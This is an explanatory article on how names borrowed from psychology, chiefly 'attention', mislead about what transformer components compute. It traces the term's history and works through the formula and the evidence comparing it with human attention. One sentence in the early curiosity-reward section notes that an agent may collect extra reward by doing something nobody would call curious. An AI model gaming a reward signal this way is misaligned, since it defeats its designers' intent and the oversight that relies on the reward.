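# Why names such as "attention" can mislead about what neural network components do

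## What does it mean to name part of a neural network after a mental process?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another. Its behaviour depends much more on values that an automatic procedure has adjusted than on rules that a programmer wrote. Such networks run chatbots, translation services, image recognition and game-playing programs. Many of their parts have names from human psychology, such as attention layers, memory cells and forget gates. Some training methods also add a "curiosity" bonus, and researchers who look inside trained networks report things like a "deception" feature. Each of these words refers to a capacity that people or animals have, and each can lead a reader to expect the part to do more than its arithmetic does. Sometimes the expectation is right, so each name needs to be checked separately.

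### What is inside a network

The basic unit, the "neuron", does only a simple calculation. It multiplies each input number by a stored number, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total, for example one that replaces any negative total with zero. The stored numbers are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of them. Units are arranged in layers, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. The values that the units produce for a particular input are called activations. They change with every input, while the parameters normally stay fixed after training.

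Training sets a network's parameters. *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019) uses the example of image classification, where the aim is a network whose outputs approximate people's judgments of what is in a picture. The training procedure runs labelled pictures through the network, and a cost function measures the mismatch between outputs and labels as a single number. Backpropagation then determines whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would lower that number. The procedure adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it, then repeats the process many times with more pictures. Nobody decides during training what any single neuron will respond to. The paper accurately calls the resulting networks "function approximators".

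Many of the borrowed names refer to parts of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are word fragments in text or small patches in an image. It represents each token as a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each with two main layers. The attention layer moves information between tokens. For each token, it takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the available tokens, using weights that it recalculates for every input, and the block adds the result to that token's own vector. The feed-forward layer then applies the same calculation to each token separately.

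Suppose a language model is given the words "The trophies in the case" and has to predict the next one. "Were" fits and "was" doesn't, because the subject is plural. The model computes its prediction from the vector at the last token, "case". Feed-forward layers process each token's vector separately, so they can't bring in information from "trophies", three words back. If the model predicts "were" because the subject is plural, some attention layer has moved that information from "trophies" to "case". We can describe all this without any psychological word except the layer's name.

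### When the name arrives

Borrowed names enter this machinery at different moments, and the moment affects what can go wrong.

Designers named attention layers and memory cells before any training took place. The code specifies what operation each part performs, but the designer can't know beforehand how a trained network will use it. An attention layer can average over tokens in any proportions. After training, it might give the most weight to the tokens that bear on the answer, or it might do something else. The names can lead readers to assume the operation has properties of the mental process that its formula lacks, or to mistake the designer's hope for a finding about the trained network.

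"Curiosity" and "boredom" are names for training signals. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment such as a video game and receives a number, the reward, that depends on how things went. Training changes the agent's parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more frequent. A curiosity signal is extra reward, which in many versions is larger when the agent predicted poorly what would happen next. Its formula is also there to read, but the signal acts on the network from outside, by changing its parameters, and the designer can switch it off when training ends. The typical mistake is to think the name describes a state of the trained agent, when it refers to a quantity used in training. An agent might also collect plenty of the extra reward by doing something that nobody would call curious.

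Unlike attention, a "deception" feature gets its name after training. A feature is a direction or pattern in a network's activations that researchers treat as representing something. They find a candidate, look at the inputs that activate it strongly, and choose a word that seems to fit. No one designed the feature, so there is no specification to compare it with. The name is a hypothesis, usually based on a sample of inputs, and it can be wrong. The pattern might respond to stories about liars, or to words like "secretly", and play no part in producing false statements.

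People have complained about the names of designed parts and training signals since at least 2018, when *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* objected to "suggestive definitions", new technical terms whose everyday meaning carries connotations that nobody has argued for. Its examples included "curiosity" and "fear" as names for techniques, and "thought vectors" and the "consciousness prior" as names for components of proposed models. The paper did not call for removing all such language, and it allowed that a properly qualified comparison may tell readers where an idea came from.

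### McDermott's argument

The classic objection is older than any of these names. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) criticized his own field for what he called wishful mnemonics. In programming, a mnemonic is an identifier that helps people remember what a piece of code is for. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's explains wishful mnemonics as identifiers named after what you would like the program to do, rather than what it does.

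McDermott had no general objection to naming things by their purpose. Programmers do it all the time, and he thought it liberating. With a routine called SORT, for example, everybody agrees on what sorting a list means, there are many well-known ways to do it, and anyone can check whether the output is in order. Readers can therefore skip some of the details without disagreeing about what the routine does.

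By contrast, a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has no agreed account of understanding to check it against, and no earlier programs that understand to compare it with. The researcher hopes to come closer to writing the first one. The research is meant to discover whether the loop implements any understanding, but choosing that name assumes that it does. McDermott wrote that, until proven innocent, such a researcher is begging the question and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself".

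McDermott's argument shows that the name is no evidence that the loop understands or that it doesn't, and that the burden of proof lies with the person who chose the name.

He offered two remedies. The first is to give the loop a blank label, such as G0034, and then try to convince oneself or anyone else that G0034 implements some part of understanding. The second is to name the loop after the operation it performs, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. If the researcher's theory is that understanding consists in finding intersections in networks of nodes, the researcher then has to state that theory as a separate claim, which other people can challenge.

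Some AI programs of the time stored knowledge as labelled nodes joined by labelled links. A node called HAPPINESS, for example, might have an "is a" link to a node called STATE-OF-MIND. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on Read the Sequences, points out that the HAPPINESS node contains nothing except its suggestive English name. McDermott advised renaming STATE-OF-MIND as G1073 and seeing whether the programmer still admires the system. The program runs just as before, but it no longer appears to have the knowledge that the reader was supplying. McDermott applied the same standard to Conniver, a programming language he had helped to create. It called its multiple databases "contexts", which he thought was a dumb choice because it implied that understanding a sentence in context would be easy.

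McDermott's argument about hand-written programs applies to neural networks with some adjustment. Replacing "attention" with G0034 throughout a transformer's code would still leave every number it computes unchanged. Transformers also have names of both types, since "feed-forward layer" describes the direction in which numbers travel and "attention layer" refers to a human capacity. But McDermott's programmer could find out what the loop did by reading it, whereas a neural network's code gives only the operations. What a trained part contributes also depends on parameters that nobody wrote, so an accurate name for the operation may still leave the part's role in the finished network unknown. Researchers usually begin with the sort of label McDermott recommended for these learned parts, referring to them by layer and index number until someone proposes a word.

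The survey *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends something close to McDermott's second remedy: "capacity-specific terminology", which describes what a system has proved able to do without encouraging guesses about its nature. But McDermott's long name describes the operation that a piece of code performs, while a capacity term describes what the system achieves, and knowing one isn't enough to determine the other.

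### The defence that everyone knows it is shorthand

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues that describing whole AI systems in mental terms can mislead the public and the press, and can also shape how experts think about their own systems without their noticing. She is answering the objection that such terms are harmless shorthand. For example, a lead researcher said that the Go program AlphaGo "thought it would win" only towards the end of a game, but the people who built it know that it has no human-like thoughts. Mitchell supports her argument with quotations from executives and researchers, which show that people talk this way. Experiments are needed to measure how this talk affects people's beliefs.

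There is better evidence for the modest claim that specialists and outsiders attach different meanings to the same word. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) observes that practitioners who say a model "learns" or "memorizes" generally don't mean that it does so exactly as a human would. They define "memorization" precisely and measure what their definitions cover. Some people outside the field, the report adds, take the word to include functionality beyond what practitioners measure. The two groups can therefore misunderstand each other even when neither says anything false, which could have serious consequences in a legal setting.

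Phil Agre, writing in 1997 about his attempts to reform AI from within, gave a reason why the habit persists. In passages quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he says the field's practical aim is to build systems whose operation people can narrate in intentional vocabulary, such as planning, choosing and reasoning. A new technique often introduces a new word of this type. Practitioners define the word formally, build a system that satisfies the definition, and regard questions about what the word "really" means as an annoyance. Agre did not think this was deliberate deception. He saw the borrowed word as part of how practitioners do their work, which would make McDermott's blank labels harder to adopt than they look.

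### Sorting out what a name implies

McDermott's test settles whether a name counts as evidence, but it does not show which parts of the comparison hold, and for most borrowed names some part does. The philosopher Mary Hesse's work on analogy in science, from the 1960s, is more useful here. The entry on *Models in Science* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her distinction between positive, negative and neutral analogies with the old model of a gas as a crowd of billiard balls. Molecules and billiard balls both have mass, so mass belongs to the positive analogy. Billiard balls are coloured and gas molecules are not, so colour belongs to the negative analogy. The neutral analogy covers properties that nobody has yet sorted, such as whether molecules present the same sort of target to one another in a collision as billiard balls do. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013),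 also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits John Maynard Keynes with introducing this terminology in 1921.

The neutral analogy, meaning the properties not yet known to be shared or unshared, makes a comparison useful because it suggests questions that nobody would otherwise have asked. It also leads people into error when they assume that one of these properties is shared. The 2013 entry describes how some nineteenth-century physicists took atoms to be like resonant tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body. Quantum theory later gave an entirely different explanation. In that case people noticed that the analogy had broken down, but the entry also warns that an analogy can become entrenched because researchers go on producing data that conform to it. A technical term makes this more likely, through a mechanism that *Troubling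 Trends* describes.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* argues that once a suggestive word has a technical meaning, every later paper has to either use the word or replace it, and both choices confuse readers.

Together, Hesse's distinction and McDermott's suspicion give a workable test for any borrowed name. One lists what the name leads one to expect, as separate statements, and checks each against the formula, or against experiments on trained networks where the formula doesn't decide it. Statements that neither can decide stay in the neutral analogy.

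Mitchell's treatment of "learning" shows how to check a specific expectation that a name raises. She argues that a machine that had learned something in the human sense should be able to use it in different contexts, and in 2021 she found that this was often not the case. Researchers can measure how well a network's training carries over to new tasks with each generation of systems, and the result can change even though people still call the process "learning."

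The word "attention" suggests that the layer favours some tokens over others, that favouring one leaves less for the rest, that the favoured tokens are the ones that matter to the output, and perhaps that something is aware of them. The layer's formula alone settles the first two claims. Testing the third requires experiments on trained networks, and the fourth depends on disputed theories of consciousness as well as on what can be measured in the layer.

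## What does an attention layer compute, and how did it get its name?

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio added the name "attention" to a 2014 paper on machine translation, to compare one step of the program with a human translator looking back at the text. Three years later another group built the transformer around a similar formula and kept the word, although most of the new layers did nothing that resembles this.

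### A translator's gaze

In 2014 a typical translation network had an encoder, which processed the source sentence word by word and produced a single vector, and a decoder, which generated the translation from that vector. The vector was the same size whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this fixed size was why such networks did badly on long sentences.

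Their own model, RNNsearch, keeps a separate vector for every source word. Before the decoder produces each translated word, a small network compares the decoder's current state with each vector and computes a score. The model converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, multiplies every source vector by its weight and adds the results. The decoder therefore gets a new mixture of source vectors for each word it produces. Training adjusts the scoring network along with the rest of the model, so nobody has to mark which French word corresponds to which English one.

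RNNsearch translated much better than the single-vector model. The researchers trained both on English-French sentences of up to 50 words and scored their translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. RNNsearch scored 26.75 and the single-vector model 17.82. RNNsearch's score also stayed steady on sentences of 50 words or more, where the other model's score fell sharply.

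The 2014 paper mostly uses the terms "soft search" and "alignment", translation researchers' term for matching source words with target words. "Attention" occurs three times, all in one passage, which includes the sentence "Intuitively, this implements a mechanism of attention in the decoder." The same passage describes a weight as reflecting the "importance" of a source vector, so the expectation that high weights mark what matters dates from the introduction of the name.

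Bahdanau later told Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, how the mechanism and its name came about, and Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?* reprints his account. He first thought of using two cursors, one moving through the source text and one through the translation, and then of letting the decoder learn where to put the cursor in the source. He says this was partly inspired by translation exercises at school, in which your gaze shifts back and forth between the two texts. He called the model RNNSearch, and Bengio added the name "attention" in one of the final passes over the paper. Bahdanau remembers the word going into the conclusion, but Turing Post found it on page four.

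Bengio's explanation, also in Turing Post, is that people translating a book look back at a word or a few words at a time, rather than reading all of it and then writing the translation from memory. He knew of earlier work on networks that attended to parts of an image, and of a longer tradition in cognitive science. He describes the weights as a "total budget of attention" that the network can split across all the source positions. The network had to be able to split it because backpropagation requires quantities that can change by small amounts, and a choice of exactly one position either stays the same or jumps.

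Both men were looking back years later, and the paper contains little more on this than the word "intuitively". Still, the comparison was fair for RNNsearch, because the decoder produced one word at a time, it had a separate source text to go back to, and Bengio says that trained networks put most of the weight in one or two places.

### The same operation under the name "memory"

Other researchers arrived at almost the same arithmetic while giving a neural network a memory. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) connected a network to a table of stored vectors that it could read and write. Each read, which they call "blurry", is a weighted average of all the rows, whereas an ordinary computer reads one address at a time. The weights again add up to 1. To set them, the network produces a vector, compares it with every row and gives more weight to similar rows. They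 described this as an attentional process for accessing memory.

The basic version of Memory Networks, a design from the same period, retrieves the stored item with the highest score, as *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) describes. To train it, people had to mark which stored sentences supported each answer. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) replaced this hard choice with graded weights, and its version could learn from questions and answers alone. It also gave each stored item two vectors, one for matching with the question and one for averaging, whereas RNNsearch had used a single vector for both.

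Sukhbaatar and colleagues say their "memory" is analogous to the attention mechanism in RNNsearch. So by 2015 two words from psychology were in use for nearly the same calculation, with "memory" referring to where the vectors are kept and "attention" to how they are weighted. A reader who met only one of the words would probably form quite different expectations depending on which it was. According to Turing Post, Bahdanau said that his lab developed its version without influence from Neural Turing Machines or Memory Networks. Jürgen Schmidhuber has claimed priority for work he published in the early 1990s, which used the plainer names FROM and TO for the counterparts of today's "key" and "value". Turing Post concludes that the ideas were very similar, but that he did not coin the term and there is no evidence that he directly influenced the 2014 paper.

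### Attention without a source text

RNNsearch still processed its sentences with recurrent networks, which work through a text one step at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrent networks and kept the attention. The paper's transformer was also a translation model with an encoder and a decoder. Some of its attention layers, like the attention in RNNsearch, draw on the encoded source sentence while the decoder produces the translation.

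The rest are self-attention layers, in which the tokens of one text draw information from each other. The term was already in use, and other researchers had applied self-attention to tasks such as reading comprehension. As far as Vaswani and colleagues knew, theirs was the first model of this type to rely on attention alone to relate tokens to each other. Most of today's large language models have no separate encoder, and self-attention is the only kind of attention they use.

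A self-attention layer computes a new mixture for every token in a text from the tokens of that same text, rather than consulting a second text from a single place. The next layer does this again with the results. Vaswani and colleagues justified the design by its computing properties, not by how people translate. Self-attention needs fewer operations than a recurrent layer when the text is short relative to the length of the vectors. A computer can process all the positions at once, and information needs only one step to get from any token to any other. Bahdanau wrote to Karpathy that he had not foreseen that attention could be used "at a lower level", as the core operation by which a network builds its representations. The name came from a comparison with a translator and stayed with the formula when its use changed.

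### The formula step by step

Vaswani and colleagues write the operation as:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Each token enters the layer as a vector. The layer multiplies this vector by three matrices of learned parameters to produce three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are tables of these vectors, with one row per token.

To update one token, the layer computes the dot product of that token's query with every key, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. This gives one score per token, which tends to be high when the query and the key point in similar directions. QKᵀ is the table of all these scores, with a row for each query and a column for each key.

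The layer then divides every score by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in each key vector, to help training. If the entries in queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has a variance of dₖ. With 64 entries per vector, as in the original transformer, scores would typically be about 8 in size. The next step exponentiates the scores, so a gap of 8 between two scores would give one token about 3,000 times the weight of the other. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that in this range small changes to the parameters have almost no effect on the weights, which provides little information about how to adjust the parameters during training. Dividing by 8 reduces the scores to a size of about 1.

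Softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. Each weight is between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The layer then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the products.

Suppose there are three tokens and the scaled scores for one query are 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to each score gives 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. The value vectors in this example have only two numbers each.

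| Token | Scaled score | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Length of that vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.665 | (1, 0) | (0.665, 0) | 0.665 |
| Second | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.245) | 0.245 |
| Third | 0 | 0.090 | (4, 4) | (0.360, 0.360) | 0.51 |

The output is the sum of the three products, (1.025, 0.605). The third token has by far the smallest weight, yet it contributes a vector of length 0.51, about twice as long as the second token's 0.245, because its value vector is long and the weights don't depend on the value vectors. Someone who saw only the weights would rank the third token last. Length is only a rough guide to a token's effect on the model's final output, but the example shows that a token with a smaller weight can contribute more to the layer's output.

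An attention layer can give some tokens more weight than others, as its name suggests, but the formula doesn't require it to. If all three scores were equal, each weight would be one third and the output would be the plain average of the values, (1.67, 1.67).

The other is that favouring one token leaves less for the rest. This is exactly true for a single query, because the weights always add up to 1. But they add up to 1 even if no key is a good match for the query. Only the differences between scores affect the weights, so scores of −8, −9 and −10 would give the same 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 as before.

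The formula does not account for word order, because rearranging the tokens, with their keys and values, leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Vaswani and colleagues therefore add to each token a vector that encodes its position before the first layer.

### Masks and heads

During training, a language model predicts the next token at every position of a text at the same time. Without a causal mask, a token's vector could draw on the token that the model is supposed to predict. The mask prevents this by replacing the score of every later token with minus infinity before the softmax step, which makes the weights of those tokens exactly zero. The remaining weights still add up to 1. If the mask removed the third token in the example, the weights of the first two would rise to 0.731 and 0.269. The first token of a text can draw only on itself, so its weight on itself is 1 whatever the score.

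An attention layer usually does the whole calculation several times in parallel, with different learned matrices each time. Each of these parallel units is called an attention head. The original transformer has eight heads per layer. Each head works with vectors of 64 numbers, and the layer joins the eight results into a vector of 512 numbers and multiplies it by another learned matrix. Vaswani and colleagues explain that a single head averages everything together, whereas several heads can draw on different positions for different kinds of information. It is therefore misleading to speak of "the attention" of a model. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers with 96 heads each, so it computes 9,216 separate sets of weights for every token.

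The term "head" is also borrowed. Graves and colleagues had used it for the parts of their system that control reading and writing, by analogy with the Turing machine rather than directly with anatomy. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer whose head moves along a tape.

### Where a head reads and what it moves

The four learned matrices of a head work in pairs. The query and key matrices determine the weights, and so which tokens the head reads from. The value matrix and the head's share of the output matrix determine what the head takes from those tokens and adds to the receiving token's vector. A review of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the pairs as independent operations that researchers can study separately. It adds that once the weights are fixed, the rest of the head is linear, meaning it only scales and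 adds numbers.

In "The trophies in the case", a head might give "trophies" a weight of 0.9 when it updates the vector at "case". This could help the model predict "were" if the head moves the information that "trophies" is plural. But another head with the same weights might move the information that "trophies" refers to a prize, or something that later layers hardly use.

The word "attention" fits the operation that sets the weights but not the other one. In the original transformer, a head's four matrices each have the same number of parameters (512 × 64), so the name doesn't describe what half of the layer's parameters do.

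### Other accurate descriptions

People who find the name unhelpful have several alternatives, and all of them are correct.

The plainest term is "data-dependent weighted average", which Bahdanau uses in Turing Post. It describes the arithmetic and makes clear that the layer recalculates its weights for every input. Unlike "attention", it also correctly implies that the result is a blend. It leaves out that the layer averages transformed versions of the tokens, and that training determines the transformation.

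Statisticians may recognise the operation as kernel smoothing. In *From kernel regression to the transformer*, Czyż (2024) says he always explains attention this way, starting from a method that Nadaraya and Watson proposed independently in the 1960s. Suppose you want to estimate the price of your house from recent sales. You could average the sale prices, giving more weight to houses that resemble yours. Your house corresponds to the query, the descriptions of the sold houses to the keys, and their prices to the values.

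*Transformers and LLM Scaling* (2024), a set of course notes, derives the transformer's scores from a common version of the method, in which the score of a data point xᵢ for a new point x is −‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h². The number h sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. The squared distance equals ‖x‖² + ‖xᵢ‖² − 2x·xᵢ. If all the vectors have the same length, the first two terms are the same for every data point, and they drop out because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax output. This leaves x·xᵢ / h², a scaled dot product, and setting h² to √dₖ gives the transformer's version.

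In a real transformer, keys vary in length, so a key can score highly partly because it is long. The similarity can also be asymmetric. In a layer without a mask, "case" might give a large weight to "trophies" while "trophies" gives almost none to "case", because each token's query differs from its key. And somebody recorded the prices in the house example, whereas a transformer computes its own values.

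A modest name like "kernel smoothing" can mislead about a system's abilities as much as a flattering one. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, rejects the conclusion that a system built from kernel smoothing can't do much. He notes that a large and able group of researchers worked on kernel methods for years and achieved nothing like what large language models can do.

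Other descriptions emphasise movement. Fleuret says in a deep learning lecture, *Attention for Memory and Sequence Translation*, that attention transports information between parts of a signal that the network identifies as it runs. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that attention layers "conditionally move and process information between context positions". Computer scientists call schemes like this message passing, and each token would be a node that sends vectors to other nodes. This description helps in following information through many layers, since what "case" receives from "trophies" in one layer can travel on from "case" in the next. It also includes the value and output matrices, which the word "attention" leaves out. But "message" suggests that the sender chooses the recipient and that the recipient can tell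 its messages apart. In a transformer, the receiving token's query helps to set the weights, and within each head everything arrives as a single sum.

"Soft lookup" is the description closest to the formula's vocabulary, because "query", "key" and "value" are also borrowed words, taken from databases. In an ordinary database, a query specifies a key, and the database returns the value stored under it. *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks* (2015) uses this language quite literally. It defines a memory as "an indexed array of objects" that a network learns to query, and fills it with Freebase, a large collection of facts.

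These terms explain well why each token needs three vectors, since what a token is matched on can differ from what it supplies. But they also suggest a database lookup, which differs from attention in several ways. Softmax always returns something, while a database lookup can return nothing. The output in the example, (1.025, 0.605), is none of the three values that went in, whereas a database returns a value as it was stored. The layer also computes its keys and values from the text it is processing, so nobody fills them in beforehand. Even the word "key" has been used differently. In Graves and colleagues' system, it means the vector that the network produces to search its memory, which transformers call the query.

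## How does transformer attention differ from attention in people?

An exact formula defines an attention layer, but psychologists still argue about what human attention is. They usually start from the fact that people can't process everything in front of them equally well. Lindsay's (2020) review, *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines attention as "the flexible control of limited computational resources".

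### Attention in people

Suppose you are waiting at a station for a friend in a red coat. You can't examine everyone at once, so you search for red and mostly ignore people in blue. Psychologists call this top-down, or goal-driven, attention, because your task determines what you select. A flashing light might draw your attention even though it has nothing to do with your friend. This is bottom-up, or stimulus-driven, attention.

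You can shift your attention with or without moving your eyes. Only a small area at the centre of the retina gives sharp vision, so each eye movement selects what you will see in detail. People make several of these movements every second. Psychologists call this kind of shift overt attention because an observer can see it. Covert attention shifts while the eyes stay still, as when you face the departures board but watch the stairs. To measure it, researchers ask people to keep looking at a central point and cue them to where a striped pattern will probably appear. People judge the stripes less well if the pattern appears somewhere else. Since their eyes haven't moved, the difference comes from what the brain does with the input.

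Lindsay reports that the effect also appears in recordings from neurons, which typically fire 20 to 30% more when attention is on the location they respond to. Attention to a feature such as red strengthens the response to red everywhere in view. People's attention also tends to be slow to return to a place they have just looked at, which pushes them to explore the rest of the scene.

### Whether the word names one thing

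William James wrote in 1890 that everyone knows what attention is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on attention quotes Karl Groos, who complained in 1896 that nobody had a generally recognised answer to the question of what attention is.

Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019), in *No one knows what attention is*, think the situation has not improved. Psychologists use "attention" for ignoring distractions, searching for a target, doing two tasks at once, combining the features of an object and waiting for something that might happen. Hommel and colleagues doubt that one set of mechanisms produces all of this. They also describe a debate, then in its fifth decade, about whether the posterior parietal cortex, a region at the back of the brain, guides attention or reflects the intention to move. They think experiments have failed to settle it because attention and intention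 don't correspond to separate processes. They advise against using "attention" as the name of a particular system in the brain.

Their other objection is that researchers use the word both for what they want to explain and for the explanation. They might say you noticed a red coat quickly because you were attending to red, but the main evidence that you were attending to red may be that you noticed the coat quickly. Britt Anderson had similarly argued in *There is no such thing as attention* (2011) that psychologists treat attention as a cause when it is an effect. In *Stop Paying Attention to Attention*, a later summary of his views from Britt Lab, he says attention is one example of a concept that has fragmented, and that this justifies getting rid of it. McDermott made much the same complaint about a program loop called UNDERSTAND, but here the suggestive name belongs to a part of human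 psychology.

Some people want to keep the word "attention". *Attention as a Unitary Concept* concludes that about half of the word's current meanings involve selection, though selection alone doesn't cover everything people ordinarily mean by it. Philosophers known as adverbialists hold that attention can be real and can explain behaviour without being a single process. They see it as a way of doing things, like haste.

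This dispute makes the comparison with transformers harder. Identifying Mary Hesse's positive and negative analogies requires knowing the properties of both things being compared, and those of human attention are unsettled. Someone who says that attention layers do or don't "really" attend could mean many different things. It is safer to compare the layers with specific findings about people, such as those from the cueing experiments.

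### Comparing the properties

Transformer attention looks most like human attention in being limited, because tokens compete for a fixed total of weight. Lindsay connects this competition with limited resources in translation models like RNNsearch, whose decoder receives a single mixed vector at each step. In a transformer, the limit applies separately to every query in every head. When GPT-3 processes a text of 1,000 tokens, it computes more than nine million sets of weights, and a token that gets almost no weight in one head may get most of it in another.

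People process some things less thoroughly because they are attending to others, but a low attention weight in a transformer doesn't reduce computation. An ordinary attention layer computes a score for every permitted pair of tokens, including pairs whose weights turn out to be close to zero. The feed-forward layers then process every token in full, whatever weight it received.

Some neural networks do save computation by selecting parts of their input. Lindsay describes a 2014 image-recognition network that processed one small patch of a picture at a time, in high resolution only at the centre, and used the information gathered so far to compute the location of the next patch. Researchers call this "hard attention", and Lindsay compares it with eye movements. Hard attention resembles overt attention in people much more closely than a transformer layer does.

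People's goals strongly affect where they look. People asked to estimate the age of someone in a picture move their eyes differently from people asked to guess that person's social status. A standard transformer for classifying images has no input for such instructions, so a given picture always produces the same attention weights. Researchers have built goals into other designs. *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* adds a signal to a convolutional network, which applies small filters across a picture. The signal adjusts the network's general-purpose processing to the current goal. The paper presents this as a parallel to how the brain tunes its visual system to a task.

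People also shift their attention over time. An image transformer computes the weights in each layer once and doesn't return to the picture. The weights differ from layer to layer, but calling this a shift of focus would be misleading because there is no single focus that could move. In each layer, every token has its own set of weights in every head.

In the brain, areas involved in planning send signals back to the visual areas that supply them with information. Lindsay describes this feedback as a likely way for goals to affect what people see. But an image transformer is feed-forward, meaning that information travels only from earlier layers to later ones, so a later layer can't change what an earlier layer computes for the same picture.

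The effect on the selected item also differs. When you attend to the stairs, your brain's response to them gets stronger. When a head gives "trophies" a weight of 0.9 while updating "case", the weight affects what the vector at "case" receives but leaves the vector at "trophies" unchanged. Some convolutional networks come closer to the brain by multiplying all the activity at a chosen location by a larger number, which Lindsay says matches the neural findings on covert attention.

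She concludes that self-attention has less in common with biological attention than the attention in earlier translation models did. In her view, it mainly produces a good encoding of the input and does little to select information for a particular task. The closest psychological counterpart she finds is priming, in which people recognise a word like "doctor" more quickly after "hospital" than after "school". Priming changes how people process a word based on what came before it, without their having to choose anything.

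### The case for "grouping" as a better name

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, call "attention" a misnomer for the self-attention layers in image transformers. They argue that nobody had specified what these layers were supposed to do, so people took the name as a description of their function. Other researchers were already likening the layers' effects to those of human visual attention, and Mehrani and Tsotsos expected the confusion to spread to brain research once scientists used such networks to model human vision.

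Mehrani and Tsotsos base their argument from the formula on relaxation labelling, an older method for interpreting images. Each place in a picture starts with a provisional label, and the method repeatedly adjusts each label to fit those around it. A compatibility function determines how well two labels fit together. In a transformer, according to Mehrani and Tsotsos, each token's vector serves as its label and the dot product of query and key serves as the compatibility function. Adding the layer's output to a token's vector moves it towards the vectors of compatible tokens, so tokens that were already similar become more so. Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people see wholes rather than separate parts, called the human version of this "grouping by similarity". Traditional relaxation labelling repeats the adjustment until the labels are consistent, while each transformer block does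 one round.

This leaves open whether the layers also do something like attention. Mehrani and Tsotsos argue that a feed-forward network can't have the top-down part of human attention, because it has no way to take in goals or feedback. At most it could have the bottom-up part, which makes an unusual item stand out. They tested several versions of five vision transformers for both grouping and this bottom-up effect: ViT, DeiT, BEiT, Swin and CvT.

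For the grouping experiment they made 1,800 images, each with four rows of shapes. The rows alternated between two groups that differed in one feature, which could be hue, saturation, lightness, shape, orientation or size. An attention layer's output has many channels, one for each number in a token's vector. For each channel, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they averaged the output over the first group of shapes (A₁), the second group (A₂) and the background (B). They then calculated two measures:

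Grouping index = |A₁ − A₂| / (A₁ + A₂)

Attention ratio = the larger of A₁ / B and A₂ / B

If A₁ is 0.6, A₂ is 0.3 and B is 0.2, the grouping index is 0.33 and the attention ratio is 3. A high index means the channel separates the two groups, and a ratio near 1 means it hardly separates the shapes from the background.

In the base ViT, the average grouping index was above 0.2 in every layer for every feature, and above 0.6 for hue in the first layer. Nearly all the other networks had averages clearly above zero, except in the first or last layer of some. The attention ratio in the base ViT stayed above 1 but fell steeply in later layers, so these layers increasingly mixed the shapes with the background.

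This is fairly weak evidence for grouping. The index can't be negative, and it is above zero whenever a channel's output differs between, say, red and blue shapes. It would therefore also be above zero for a layer that only passed the colours on.

The other experiment is more informative. People notice a single red shape among black ones almost immediately, and a layer with bottom-up attention ought to make such a shape stand out. Mehrani and Tsotsos used 2,514 artificial images, each a 7 × 7 grid with one item that differed in colour, orientation or size, and 2,001 photographs of similar objects with an odd one out. They averaged all the channels of a layer's output into one map of the picture. They then simulated a person's gaze on the artificial images. They started at the highest point on the map, covered it up, moved to the next highest point and counted how many of these "fixations"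 it took to reach the odd item.

The maps from most of the base ViT's attention layers did worse than guessing, which would find the item within 15 fixations in about 6% of images and within 100 in about 40%. In most of the other networks, the attention maps also failed to beat chance. Maps of the token vectors after each block had added the attention output generally did better than chance, which is odd if the attention layer is the part that picks out what matters.

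On the photographs, Mehrani and Tsotsos divided the highest score on the odd object by the highest score on the other objects. This ratio should be above 1, but it was clearly below 1 in all the networks, except in later layers of two BEiT versions. In earlier research, the best specialised program for predicting what stands out had reached 1.4. A similar ratio of background to odd object should be below 1, but the best earlier figure they cite is 1.52, so the specialised programs also had trouble with these photographs.

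The results count against the expectation that an attention layer highlights what stands out to people. They are weaker evidence about the attention weights, because Mehrani and Tsotsos chose to measure the layer's output, which is what affects later processing. Averaging the channels could also hide a strong signal in a few of them that later layers can use. The networks had also mostly learned to classify pictures, a task that does little to train them to mark the item that differs from the rest.

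### Do similar tokens really attract each other?

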